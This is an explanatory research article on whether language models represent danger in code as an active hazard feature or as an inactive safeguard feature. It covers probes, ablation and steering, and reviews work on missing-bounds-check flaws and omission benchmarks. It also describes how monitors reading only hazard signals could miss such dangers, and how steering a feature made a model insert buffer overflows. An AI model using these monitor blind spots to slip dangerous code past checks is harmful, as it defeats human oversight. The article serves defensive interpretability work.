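# When models represent danger as the absence of safeguards rather than the presence of hazards

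## What does it mean to represent danger as a missing safeguard?

People now rely on language models to judge whether text, including program code, is dangerous. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these models, often look for an internal signal that switches on when the model processes something dangerous. But some text is dangerous because of what it leaves out, such as a program that never checks the data it receives or medical advice that lacks a necessary warning. A model could represent this kind of danger through a danger signal that switches on or a safety signal that stays off. A monitor that checks only for danger signals will miss dangers represented only by the absence of a safety signal.

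For example, a short function in the programming language C takes a name that a user has typed and copies it into a 24-byte buffer, a block of memory with a fixed size.

```c
void store_name(const char *input) {
    char buf[24];
    if (strlen(input) >= sizeof(buf)) return;
    strcpy(buf, input);
}
```

The third line is the safeguard. It measures the input and stops the function if the name won't fit. Delete that line and the function still runs, and it still works for every short name. Given a long one, `strcpy` keeps writing past the end of the buffer, over whatever the program happens to store next to it. MITRE's *CWE-120* describes this flaw with an almost identical 24-byte example, and warns that attackers can often use such an overflow to run code of their own. (CWE is the Common Weakness Enumeration, the standard numbered list of types of software flaw.)

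Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The dangerous version of this function is the same as the safe version except that it lacks one line. All of its tokens also occur in the safe version, so a model can't detect the danger by finding a suspicious word.

Real software flaws can be missing checks too. A security advisory from the FreeBSD operating system project (FreeBSD, 2026) describes a routine that copied part of each incoming network packet into a buffer without checking that it would fit. According to Anthropic's public record of the bug, *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN* (2026), the buffer held 128 bytes and the routine filled the first 32 itself, which left 96 bytes for a field that could be as long as 400. Johnston's fix, *rpcsec_gss* (2026), added a test that rejects any field longer than the remaining space, and changed the old code only by moving one line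 up to make room for the test. The advisory credits the discovery to Nicholas Carlini, who was using Anthropic's model Claude. This example shows that models can help find missing checks, but not how they represent them internally.

### Omission and commission

The unchecked copy is dangerous because it lacks a check that should be there. The best-known case is probably Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. The project's advisory (OpenSSL, 2014) attributes the flaw to "a missing bounds check", which let an attacker read up to 64 kilobytes of a computer's memory. The patch, *Add heartbeat extension bounds check* (Henson, 2014), compares the length that a message declares with the length of what arrived. An answer that recommends a dose of a painkiller but omits the caveat for people with liver disease is dangerous in the same way, though each sentence in it may be true.

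In a danger of commission, the harmful thing is present and can be identified. Instructions for building a weapon are an obvious example. ImperialViolet's *Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (2014) describes a less obvious one in the code Apple's devices used to verify a server's signature. The line `goto fail;` appeared twice. The first copy belonged to an `if` statement, but the second ran every time. It skipped the rest of the verification while the function still held a value meaning success, so the signature check never failed.

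You can roughly tell the two apart by the repair, since you fix the FreeBSD routine by adding a line and the Apple code by deleting one. The result for an attacker is much the same, because a protection doesn't work in either case, so the distinction has to be based on the input rather than the harm. The words also have a narrower use in security research. *An Empirical Study of Tactical Vulnerabilities* (Santos, Tarrit and colleagues, 2019) counts a weakness as omission when a design lacks a safeguard it needs, but reserves "commission" for choosing the wrong safeguard, such as trusting a computer because of its network address.

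Missing safeguards have become a more pressing problem now that models write so much code. For *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), security experts audited 20 failed attempts by each of six models. One model, Kimi-K3, tended to build only what the specification spelled out, so its programs were "functionally thorough with the defenses missing". A human or automated reviewer who scans such a program for something bad may find nothing wrong with any line.

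### The parts of a language model

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers, each of which updates it. The numbers that any part of the network produces while processing an input are called that part's activations. The model converts the final list into a prediction of the next token, which might be "vulnerable" or "safe" if the prompt asked whether some code is secure. *Dissecting the Black Box* (Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann, 2026) examined Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that has 26 layers and keeps a list of 2,304 numbers for each token.

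Each layer of that model contains eight attention heads, which carry information from one place in the text to another. At `strcpy`, for example, a head can bring in what the model has already computed about the `strlen` line above. The rest of the layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), made of small units called neurons, which process one position at a time.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or a program having tested a length. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) notes that there is a good deal of evidence that features correspond to directions in the activations. A direction assigns a fixed weight to each activation, and the larger the weighted sum, the more active the feature. A hazard feature is active when something dangerous is present or when the model has recognised a danger. A protective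 feature either is active when a safeguard is present or supports safe behaviour in the model itself.

Finding the directions is hard because a concept may not correspond to any single neuron. Researchers therefore often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. These entries are called latents, and researchers hope that each one corresponds to one feature. SAEs aren't always necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAEs.

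A linear probe is a simpler tool, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. A researcher might train one on the activations from a few hundred checked and unchecked copies, then test it on new functions. If it classifies those correctly, the activations contain enough information to distinguish checked code from unchecked code.

Unlike probes and SAEs, which only read a model, ablation removes a component's contribution to see how the output changes. Al Atiiq and colleagues ablated whole layers by replacing their activations with the average over the dataset, and individual heads and neurons by setting them to zero.

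Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations, or subtracting one, to change what the model does. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a common way to find the direction, which is to record the activations for two contrasting kinds of text and take the difference. Al Atiiq and colleagues averaged the activations for safe code and injected that average while the model was reading vulnerable code, to see whether this would change its verdict.

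### Three ways to reach the same verdict

Suppose a model calls the unchecked copy vulnerable and the checked copy safe. At least three mechanisms would produce that pair of answers.

On the hazard account, a hazard feature is active on the unchecked copy but not on the checked one. Features of roughly this kind exist. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on security vulnerabilities. When the researchers set it to five times its highest observed value, the model wrote a buffer overflow into the code it was generating. The hazard account doesn't explain where the feature gets its signal, since the dangerous function contains no token that the safe one lacks. The feature could rely on a crude cue in the order of the text, because removing the check puts the copy directly after the line that declares the buffer. Such a feature would fail as soon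 as a harmless line separated the two.

On the presumption account, the model instead starts with "vulnerable" as its default verdict, perhaps because the prompt has asked about vulnerabilities. A protective feature that responds to the length check cancels this default. In the unchecked copy nothing cancels it, so the verdict stays "vulnerable" without any part of the network having to recognise that the check is missing. Al Atiiq and colleagues brought this idea into the discussion of code models when they reported that Gemma 2 2B relies mainly on attention heads that respond to safe patterns.

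On the context account, the model combines information about a risk context, meaning a situation that needs a safeguard, with the fact that the protective feature normally active there is inactive. Copying data of unknown length into a fixed buffer is one such context. A network can combine information in this way, since *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) shows how to construct a unit that responds to one concept only while another is absent. The paper calls the general phenomenon encoded absence, meaning that a unit's activation is higher when a concept is missing because the concept's presence would inhibit the unit.

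Unlike the buffer-copy pair, a function that only returns the number 7, with no copy and no check, can separate the presumption account from the context account. A model that treats code as dangerous unless a safeguard is present should classify this function as vulnerable, while a model that also requires a risk context should classify it as safe.

The hazard account is harder to distinguish from the context account, because they may describe successive stages of one computation. A unit that is active when there is a copy and no check functions as a hazard feature for every later layer. The accounts therefore disagree about whether and where the network converts the missing check into an active signal. If it does so in an early layer, many later layers may carry a direction that a monitor could read. If the network combines the information about the copy and the check only in the final step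 that produces the word "vulnerable", it may contain no hazard feature for the monitor to find.

### Why absence alone is not enough

Nearly all text, such as a recipe, lacks a bounds check. A unit that responded only to the absence of bounds checks would be active almost all the time and would carry almost no information for the rest of the network. To represent danger as a missing check, the model must also represent somewhere that a check was needed.

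This also holds within C code. The line `strcpy(buf, "Smith")` needs no length check, because five letters and the end marker always fit into 24 bytes. Missing checks may be normal even where checks matter. *Broken by Default*, a 2026 study of AI-generated code, says that C code on the internet overwhelmingly lacks overflow guards where programs compute how much memory to allocate.

*Broken by Default* gives this as the likely reason that models also leave out the guards, even when the prompt tells them to prevent overflows. If that is right, a missing guard isn't unusual in the text that models learn from, so a network can't detect the danger just by picking out unusual text.

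People who use AI to find flaws add the risk context by hand. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) first had the model rank every file in a project from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that parses raw data from the internet might get a 5. The search then starts with the high-ranking files. The ranking identifies where a missing check would be harmful, but doesn't establish that any check is missing.

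Sometimes the need for a safeguard isn't visible in the function itself. *Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026) discusses a function in libvirt, a library for managing virtual machines, that sets how long the software waits for a reply. Every line of the function is correct, but it lacks a check to reject callers with read-only access, so such a caller can set the waiting time to zero and disrupt the service. The omission is apparent only from neighbouring functions, which have the check. The paper's detection system, also called Antaeus, therefore compares each suspicious function with similar code in the same project and discards any complaint that applies equally to all of that code.

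Armillotta and colleagues also observe that a model given a sensitive-looking operation in isolation tends to report missing safeguards, whether or not the surrounding code supplies them. This seems to fit the context account better than a blanket presumption of danger, since the reports follow sensitive operations. But more than one internal mechanism could produce these outputs.

The safeguard also has to fit the risk. Carlini and colleagues describe a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, where the code checked that the end of a range of data was within bounds but never checked the start. Together with a second bug, this let an attacker crash the machine remotely. A protective feature that represented only the presence of a range check would be active on that code, even though the check didn't make it safe.

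### The input, the activations and the verdict

Showing that a model detects a missing check requires more than showing that the code lacks one. There are three separate questions. The first is whether the code lacks a check it needs, which anyone can answer without examining the model. The second is what the model's activations encode, which probes and SAEs can provide evidence about. The third is which of the encoded information causes the model's verdict, and answering it requires an intervention such as ablation or steering.

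A model that flags every `strcpy` will correctly flag an unchecked copy without representing the missing check. Its mistake shows only when it also flags the checked version. A model may also have the relevant information in a form that is awkward to use. *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (2026) found that code models carry a vulnerability signal that is clearer in the difference between two versions of a function than as a label for one function alone. Someone who asks such a model for a verdict usually has only one version.

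A probe can separate the checked copies from the unchecked copies perfectly, with a high score meaning "vulnerable", and still leave it unclear what the score reflects. The score could be high because a hazard feature is active, or because a protective feature, to which the probe gives a negative weight, is inactive. In either case, the model may be computing its answer from something the probe doesn't measure.

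## How can a neural network signal that something is absent?

A missing line of code leaves no token for a network to process, yet it can still raise an activation inside the network. Hesse and colleagues define encoded absence by what happens when the missing concept comes back. Write *x* for the rest of the input and *C* for whether the concept is there (1) or missing (0). The unit *f* encodes the absence when the concept's return lowers its activation:

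f(x, C = 1) < f(x, C = 0)

The definition compares two versions of one input, so a correlation with absence isn't enough to satisfy it. When a unit that responds to French is active, the input usually contains no bounds checks, but pasting one into a French paragraph may not change the unit's activation. The definition also covers only one context *x* at a time. A unit may encode the absence of a check inside a function that copies data but not elsewhere.

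### Building the unit

To signal that a concept is absent, a unit needs a negative, or inhibitory, weight from something that is active when the concept is present. It also needs a source of positive input, or there would be no activation for the concept to lower. That input can come from another concept, an average over the previous layer, or the unit's bias, a constant it adds regardless of the input.

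Take the buffer example again. Let *copy* be 1 if a function copies data of unknown length into a fixed buffer and 0 if it doesn't, and let *check* be 1 if the function tests the length. Many networks pass a unit's total through a ReLU, an operation that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Two candidate units then behave like this:

| Function | copy | check | ReLU(copy − check) | ReLU(1 − check) |
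|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies without a check | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies with a check | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither copies nor checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Checks but doesn't copy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

`ReLU(copy − check)` is active only for the dangerous function. In the bottom row, the subtraction gives −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so an unnecessary check gives the same output as ordinary harmless code.

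`ReLU(1 − check)` has a constant as its positive input, where `ReLU(copy − check)` has the copy feature, and it is active on nearly everything. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 20 functions out of 1,000 contain a risky copy, that 10 of those have the check, and that 5 other functions have a check but no copy. `ReLU(1 − check)` is active on 985 functions, of which 10 are dangerous, while `ReLU(copy − check)` is active on only those 10. The presumption and context accounts also differ in their positive input, which is the constant in the presumption account and the copy feature in the context account.

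Real activations can take values other than 0 and 1. If the copy feature is at 3 and the check feature is at 1, the unit's output is 2, so it flags the function even though the function has its check. An inhibitory weight of 3 would prevent that. The subtraction also doesn't distinguish the right check for this copy from a wrong one, unless the check feature encodes that information.

Hesse and colleagues extend the definition from single units to directions, which makes it very easy to satisfy. Suppose a direction represents the length check, so its weighted sum is higher when the check is present. Reversing the sign of every weight gives a direction that is more active when the check is missing, without changing the network. As long as the network only adds and subtracts, an active absence signal and an inactive protective feature are two descriptions of the same numbers. A ReLU makes them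 different, because it sets the absence signal to 0 for all the harmless functions but not for the unchecked copy.

### Encoded absences in image models

All of the paper's experiments use image models. The simplest copies a fruit fly circuit in which rightward motion excites certain neurons and leftward motion inhibits them. An approaching predator produces motion in several directions at once, and the inhibition helps the fly distinguish it from something that only moves right. Hesse and colleagues set the weights of a two-layer network by hand to do the same with pairs of video frames. The first layer detects motion in each direction. One output then subtracts leftward motion from rightward motion, with weights of 1 and −1, while the other averages the two. The subtracting output distinguishes purely rightward motion from motion in both directions. This shows that the construction works,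 but not that training would produce it.

In one experiment, a small network was trained on 20,000 images, each containing 8 to 12 red, blue or purple pixels. Half of the images also had one green pixel, and the network had to detect whether it was there. The output for "no green pixel" received a positive weight from the channel that responds to red and blue and a negative weight from the channel that responds to green. The network had no bias terms, so the other pixels had to supply the positive input. A unit can also encode an absence that doesn't help with the task, since the output for "green pixel" learned to be lower when red pixels were present, even though red pixels don't indicate whether a green one is there.

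The paper then examines three ordinary classifiers trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. VGG19 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer, which uses attention. For each unit in the last layer before the classification step, the researchers took the 100 images that activated it most, pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each, and measured the average activation again. Some patches were random, and others were image regions that activated the unit most or least.

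| Model | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

The numbers are comparable only within a row. The transformer's numbers are the lowest activation anywhere in the image, because a patch in the corner barely affected its summary token. In all three models, the least activating patches lowered the activation much more than a random patch did. The effect was statistically significant for all 512 units in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in ViT-B/16.

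Those counts are less striking than they sound. The researchers chose patches for their low activations, and for the convolutional networks they then averaged over the whole image, so some drop was close to guaranteed. Any inhibition also satisfies the definition. Nearly every unit encodes the absence of something, but that is little evidence that a network encodes one particular absence, such as that of a safeguard.

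Features of one dog breed often inhibited units that mattered for recognising a similar breed. A unit important for Border Collies, for example, was less active when a patch showed parts of a Leonberger. This makes sense because ruling out the nearest alternative helps a lot with fine distinctions. However, the researchers picked the illustrated patches by hand.

An older method describes units with logical formulas, some of which contain a NOT. It negates concepts that don't overlap with the regions where the unit is active. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in these negated concepts, the average activation in VGG19 was 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches. The units were inactive around those concepts but weren't inhibited by them.

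The inhibition changes some of the model's answers. Pasting eight of the least activating patches around the border of an image changed ResNet-50's answer 84% of the time, against 8% for random patches. Most of that 84% came from what the patches contained, since a patch showing another animal also adds evidence for that animal. When the researchers allowed activations to fall but not to rise, the least activating patches changed the answer 8.2% of the time, against 3.5% for random patches.

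### Why the usual explanation methods miss absences

Attribution methods score each part of an input by how much it contributed to an output. If a model calls an image a Border Collie partly because it contains no Leonberger snout, the image has no snout to score. Similarly, in the unchecked copy, an attribution method could highlight `strcpy` but not the missing check. Many methods also report only the size of a contribution and drop its sign, which hides inhibition even when the inhibiting concept is present.

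Feature visualisation has a related problem. It finds or generates the inputs that activate a unit most, and if the unit encodes the absence of a concept, those inputs lack that concept. Someone looking at the top examples for `ReLU(copy − check)` would see many buffer copies and might well label the unit "copies data into a buffer".

Hesse and colleagues change each method slightly. Their non-target attribution computes the scores for one class on images from other classes. The Leonberger's snout is now in the picture, and it gets a negative score for "Border Collie". The equivalent for code would be to compute the scores for the verdict "vulnerable" on the checked function, where the length check should get a negative score. For feature visualisation, they search for the inputs that minimise a unit's activation before the ReLU, because after it an input that strongly inhibits the unit gives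 zero, just as an unrelated input does. Sparse autoencoders whose latents can't go below zero have the same limitation.

On the hand-built motion detector, the standard methods highlighted only the rightward motion, and the modified ones revealed the leftward motion that inhibits the output. Computing every class's scores on every other class's images would take a great deal of computation with the full ImageNet dataset, so for ResNet-50 the researchers computed scores only for the ten images containing a unit's least activating patches. The average negative attribution was 178, against 112 for ten random images. The difference is real but noisy, and a negative score alone doesn't prove that the unit encodes an absence. Proving that also requires adding the concept and checking whether the activation falls.

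### A skin classifier that relied on a missing patch

An encoded absence can also remain after an attempt to remove a bias. In a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, the benign cases often include a colourful patch next to the lesion, and a classifier can learn to rely on it. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this correlation by putting an artificial patch in every benign training image and in no malignant one. They trained classifiers in three ways and tested them on balanced image sets, where guessing scores 50%.

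| Training method | Patches on benign images, as in training | No patches | Patches on malignant images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 99% | 51% | 2% |
| Penalty on patch as evidence for "benign" | 92% | 77% | 41% |
| Penalty on patch for both outputs | 89% | 81% | 59% |

The uncorrected classifier had learned little besides the patch. The usual correction adds a training penalty whenever the patch contributes to the output "benign". That helped, but the classifier could still treat a missing patch as evidence of malignancy. When the researchers added patches to the malignant images, it recognised only 17% of them as malignant. Penalising the patch's effect on the output "malignant" as well raised this to 43%.

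The reversed test suggests that the second penalty does not remove the bias. The patch still has a large effect on the corrected classifier, which recognises 88% of malignant lesions without a patch and 43% with one. The paper concludes that the penalty does remove the bias, because the classifier's 81% on images without patches equals the score of one that never saw the bias in training. The double penalty still did better in the comparison, including on the reversed test when only half of the training images carried the bias (64% against 46%) and, by a smaller margin, with a vision transformer (60% against 56%).

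Hesse and colleagues leave language models to future work. The vision transformer shows that attention doesn't prevent a network from encoding absences, but an image has no equivalent of a deleted line of code. Removing a dog's snout from a photograph leaves something else in those pixels, while deleting a line of code leaves no gap in the text.

### Attention and the missing line

An attention head computes a key for each token, which is a list of numbers that reflects the information the token offers, and a query for the position it is processing. It gives more weight to tokens whose keys match the query and copies a weighted mix of their information to that position. A deleted line has no key for a query to match, which *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) proposes as the reason language models are bad at noticing omissions.

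In a benchmark by Fu and colleagues, a model sees an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and has to list the removed lines. The documents are poems, sequences of numbers, and GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Answers are scored by F1, a measure that is high only if the model finds most of the missing lines and lists few others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, averaged 69.6%. It scored 96.0% on numbers, 72.7% on poems, and 40.0% on pull requests, where no other model did better. A simple program could solve the benchmark by comparing the documents line by line.

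Additions were much easier to find than deletions. When the researchers inserted lines about Harry Potter instead of deleting text, the three models they tested scored around 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on pull requests. But a line about Harry Potter stands out in a poem or a program, so the two tests differ in more than whether text was added or removed.

The most direct test of the attention argument used placeholders. Fu and colleagues put a marker reading "missing line" in place of each deletion, which gave the model a token to read at each gap. Without its reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and its score on pull requests rose from 35.7% to 64.9%. Even a row of ten underscores brought the average to 81.3%. This fits the argument, but the marker also makes the task much easier, because the model no longer has to detect the gap and only has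 to look up what belongs there. Pull requests also remained hard with every gap marked, so a lack of tokens can't be the whole problem.

Later results support this. The public leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* lists only the original 14 models, with a top score of 71.2%. But *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues, 2026) reran the benchmark with Claude 4 Sonnet while testing a format for reproducing experiments. The model scored 98.6% on poems, 100% on numbers and 44.7% on pull requests, averaging 81.1%. On pull requests it found 99.9% of the deleted lines but listed about 13 lines per case when fewer than 4 were missing, so its mistake was reporting lines that were still there rather than failing to notice gaps. With a more generic prompt it listed 26 lines per case, and its score fell to 23.4%.

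These scores aren't a clean comparison with the 2025 ones. Benjelloun and colleagues' first full run scored much lower, with a combined F1 of 71.3% over all cases. They reached 96.1% by running the test in smaller batches and repeating those that failed quality checks. Claude 4 Sonnet is also an old model now. Still, a network that uses attention could nearly solve two of the three tasks that were supposed to expose a basic limitation of attention.

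The reason is probably that this benchmark includes the original, which still contains the deleted line's tokens. At the first line after a gap, an attention head can attend to the same line in the original and retrieve information about the different line that came before it there. The model can then compare that line with the one before the gap, since both are in its input.

The construction from image models suggests a way around the problem even without an original document. Suppose an attention head at `strcpy` has a query that matches length checks. If there is a check, the head retrieves a signal for it. If there isn't, the head's attention goes to other tokens and no such signal arrives. A neuron in the following MLP can then compute `ReLU(copy − check)` at the position of `strcpy`, so the head never has to attend to the gap. A monitor would also have to look at that position, because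 the gap itself has no activations. The network still needs a positive input, here `copy`, to indicate that a check belongs there. In AbsenceBench, the original document provides that input.

### Noticing a gap with no original to compare

Without an original for comparison, the model has to rely on what it has learned about how such things normally look. Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MissingBench-Verified* by removing one essential part from a photographed object, such as the handlebar from a bicycle, and asking models whether the part was visible. Each model saw one image at a time. Nine models released in 2026 answered correctly on 94% to 100% of the original photos, but answered "not visible" on only 40% to 70% of the 452 edited ones. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 46.9%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 54.2%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest at 70.1%. People scored 97.6%.

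Here the question names the part, so the model doesn't need to work out what to look for. But the models tend to report a handlebar even when the bicycle has none, seemingly because they expect one. A model that has mostly seen safe code might similarly report a check that is missing.

The information may still be inside the model. Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations of one open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to separate edited photos from originals. From the second layer onwards, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.94, where AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one and 0.5 is guessing. The model's immediate answers reached an AUROC of 0.82, and after reasoning it classified only 29% of the edited photos correctly. Adding the average difference between edited-photo and original-photo activations to the model's activations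 raised its accuracy after reasoning from 62.6% to 71.7%, averaged over both kinds of photo.

The model seems to register the absence and then fail to report it, but the probe may instead have learned to detect the editing. The edits left traces, which people rated at 2.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.4 for the untouched photos. The probe also works from the second layer on, so it could be responding to something as simple as texture.

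*Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes a possible absence signal in models that generate images from text. During the early steps, before a requested concept appears in the image, probes on certain attention heads strongly indicate that it is missing. The user's request supplies the expectation that the concept will be present. However, the probes may only be detecting a presence signal that is still weak, and a probe on checked and unchecked code has the same ambiguity.

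Text offers fewer traces of an edit. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied models that check clinical notes against a transcript of the consultation. The transcript contains the missing fact, but notes normally leave out most of what people say, and no earlier version of the note shows where something was removed, so nobody knows where to put a placeholder. The researchers removed, added or altered one fact in a note and tested whether a model scored the damaged note lower than the intact one. Across eight ways of prompting it, the model did so for 79% to 94% of the notes with added or altered content, but for only 50% to 63% of the notes with omissions, where 50% is chance.

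Fox and colleagues got better results by having the model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each was in the note. A multi-step version flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the intact ones. A single prompt that follows the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, so both versions still missed most omissions. The single prompt had been close to chance when the model could not reason before answering. The eight original designs did not allow reasoning either, so part of the gain may come from the reasoning. Like the construction in image models, the method first establishes what should be there and then looks for what is unmatched.

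Coming up with the expected items is hard. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested models as reviewers of lists of acceptable answers. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters caught wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones, even though they readily proposed additions to lists that were already complete. With a 72-billion-parameter model, the ratio fell to 2.3, but largely because the model proposed far more additions overall, about 5.5 per complete list instead of 1.1. It recovered 37.5% of the missing entries. For a frontier model the ratio was about 1.4 to 1.5, so the difficulty seems to shrink as models improve.

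## What evidence would tell a missing safeguard from a present hazard?

Researchers often look for a model's representation of danger by averaging its activations over vulnerable code, averaging them over safe code, and subtracting:

d = average(vulnerable) − average(safe)

Reversing the subtraction gives −d, so two researchers could measure the same thing and publish it under different names, one as a vulnerability direction (d) and the other as a safety direction (−d).

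Linear probes have the same ambiguity. If you reverse the sign of every weight and flag low scores instead of high ones, a vulnerability score becomes a safety score with the same accuracy.

High accuracy is therefore consistent with both an active hazard feature and an inactive protective one. To find out which group is unusual, you need to compare both with a third, such as ordinary functions with no risky copy and no check. If only the unchecked copies resemble the ordinary functions along d, the direction probably tracks a protective feature. If only the checked copies do, it probably tracks a hazard feature.

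Carefully matching safe and vulnerable examples doesn't settle whether a model represents a missing safeguard or a present hazard. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) uses matched safe and vulnerable programs for five types of flaw, including 1,344 pairs for path traversal, where an attacker can reach files outside the intended folder. Both programs in each of these pairs answer the same prompt, so the prompt's wording can't explain the difference between them. The paper uses the resulting "safe-vs-vulnerable axis" for both probes and steering, but the pairs alone don't show which end of the axis corresponds to an active feature.

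### Pairs made from patches

Researchers also build pairs from patches, using the function before the fix as the vulnerable example and the function after it as the safe one. When the fix adds a check, as in FreeBSD and OpenSSL, the vulnerable function is also shorter and lacks the check, so a probe can succeed by detecting any of these properties. *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* statistically removed the effect of code length before training probes on eight models, but the tokens of an added check still occur only in the safe version.

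Other patches replace a dangerous function call with a safer one, which removes one thing and adds another. Hesse and colleagues point out the same problem with explanation methods that swap content between images. If the model's answer changes, the cause could be the removed concept, the added one, or both.

Patches that delete code are a useful contrast to patches that add checks. The fix for Apple's bug removed a duplicated line, and both versions contain the signature check. If a probe trained on added checks also separates pairs like this one, its direction probably tracks more than the presence of checks. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might represent different flaws along different directions. *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* leaves open whether one direction is enough for all types of vulnerability.

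### What ablation should change

Ablation can separate the accounts because removing a protective feature and removing a hazard feature should cause different mistakes. Suppose the model answers "vulnerable" whenever some internal score is positive. If danger is the default and a protective feature cancels it, a simple version of the score is

score = 1 − 2 × check

If safety is the default and a hazard feature overrides it, the score is

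score = −1 + 2 × hazard

Both formulas give +1 for the unchecked copy and −1 for the checked one. But setting `check` to zero makes the score +1 for every function, so the checked copy looks dangerous. Setting `hazard` to zero makes it −1 for every function, so the unchecked copy looks safe.

The context account allows both kinds of mistake. Its score could be −1 + 2 × ReLU(copy − check), and a researcher might remove either input.

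| Account | Feature removed | Verdict on checked copy | Verdict on unchecked copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger by default | Protective (`check`) | Changes to "vulnerable" | Stays "vulnerable" |
| Safety by default | Hazard | Stays "safe" | Changes to "safe" |
| Context | Protective (`check`) | Changes to "vulnerable" | Stays "vulnerable" |
| Context | Risk context (`copy`) | Stays "safe" | Changes to "safe" |

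The presumption account and the context account therefore make the same prediction about removing the protective feature. A function that only returns the number 7 can still distinguish them, because on the context account it should look safe both before and after the ablation. In the last row, removing the copy feature makes the unchecked copy look safe, but that feature is just as active on checked copies, so it isn't a hazard feature. Removal alone doesn't show this, so a researcher also has to compare the feature's activations on both versions.

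Overall accuracy can hide the result. If half of the test functions are vulnerable, a model that labels them all vulnerable and one that labels them all safe both score 50%, so evaluators have to report the error rates for vulnerable and safe functions separately. Removing the same number of randomly chosen components also helps as a control, because a damaged model may give the same answer for every function.

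The method used to remove the feature matters even more. Suppose danger is the default but a little weaker, so that the score is 0.8 − 2 × check. The intact model classifies both versions correctly, scoring the unchecked copy 0.8 and the checked one −1.2. If half of the functions have the check, the average value of `check` is 0.5. Replacing the feature with this average in effect gives each unchecked function half a safeguard. Every function then scores −0.2, so the model classifies them all as safe. Its detection of vulnerable code falls from 100% to zero, even though it has no hazard feature. Setting the feature to zero instead would make the model classify every function as vulnerable.

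Al Atiiq and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole layers with averages but set those of heads and neurons to zero, so the same change in accuracy could mean something different in each experiment.

A researcher can also remove a direction rather than a unit. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, describe the standard operation, which subtracts the part of the activations that lies along the direction. For a direction d of length 1 and activations x, the full version is

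x′ = x − d(d · x)

Removing a direction d from a model's activations is the same operation as removing −d, because the two minus signs cancel in the projection. Removing the "vulnerability direction" therefore has the same effect as removing the "safety direction". Only the mistakes the model makes afterwards can help show whether the direction carried a feature for safeguards or for hazards.

### Varying the risk and the safeguard separately

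For ablation, a researcher must already have a feature to remove. A 2×2 test can help find one by varying the risk context and the safeguard independently. In the `store_name` function from earlier, this takes two versions of two lines:

```c
if (strlen(input) >= sizeof(buf)) return;  // safeguard
if (strlen(input) == 0) return;            // no safeguard

strcpy(buf, input);                        // risk
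strcpy(buf, "Smith");                      // no risk
```

Taking one line from each pair gives four functions. The only dangerous one rejects empty names but copies names of any other length. All four contain `strlen`, `return` and `strcpy` and are about equally long, so those crude cues can't explain a difference between them.

The researcher then measures a unit's activation on each function, at the copy or later, because the tokens before the copy can't carry information about it. The quantity of interest is the interaction. It is the change in activation from removing the safeguard when there is a risk, minus the change from removing it when there is none. Idealised units would give these results:

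| Unit | Risk, no safeguard | Risk, safeguard | No risk, no safeguard | No risk, safeguard | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `check` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `copy` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(1 − check) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(copy − check) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Check that guards a risky copy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

A unit that represents only the risk or only the safeguard, or that just adds the two, should show an interaction of zero. A clear interaction means that the network has combined them non-additively. Either a hazard feature or a protective feature that responds only to checks guarding a risky copy could produce it.

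For a direction, these two cases differ in which of the four functions stands out from the other three. The direction behaves like a hazard feature if the unchecked copy stands out, and like a protective feature if the checked copy does. The sign of the interaction can't separate the cases, because which way the direction points is arbitrary, and reversing it flips the sign without changing which function stands out.

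Pairs made from patches provide only the first two columns of numbers, where `ReLU(1 − check)` and `ReLU(copy − check)` are identical. More of this data therefore cannot distinguish a unit that is active on nearly all code from one that is active only on dangerous code.

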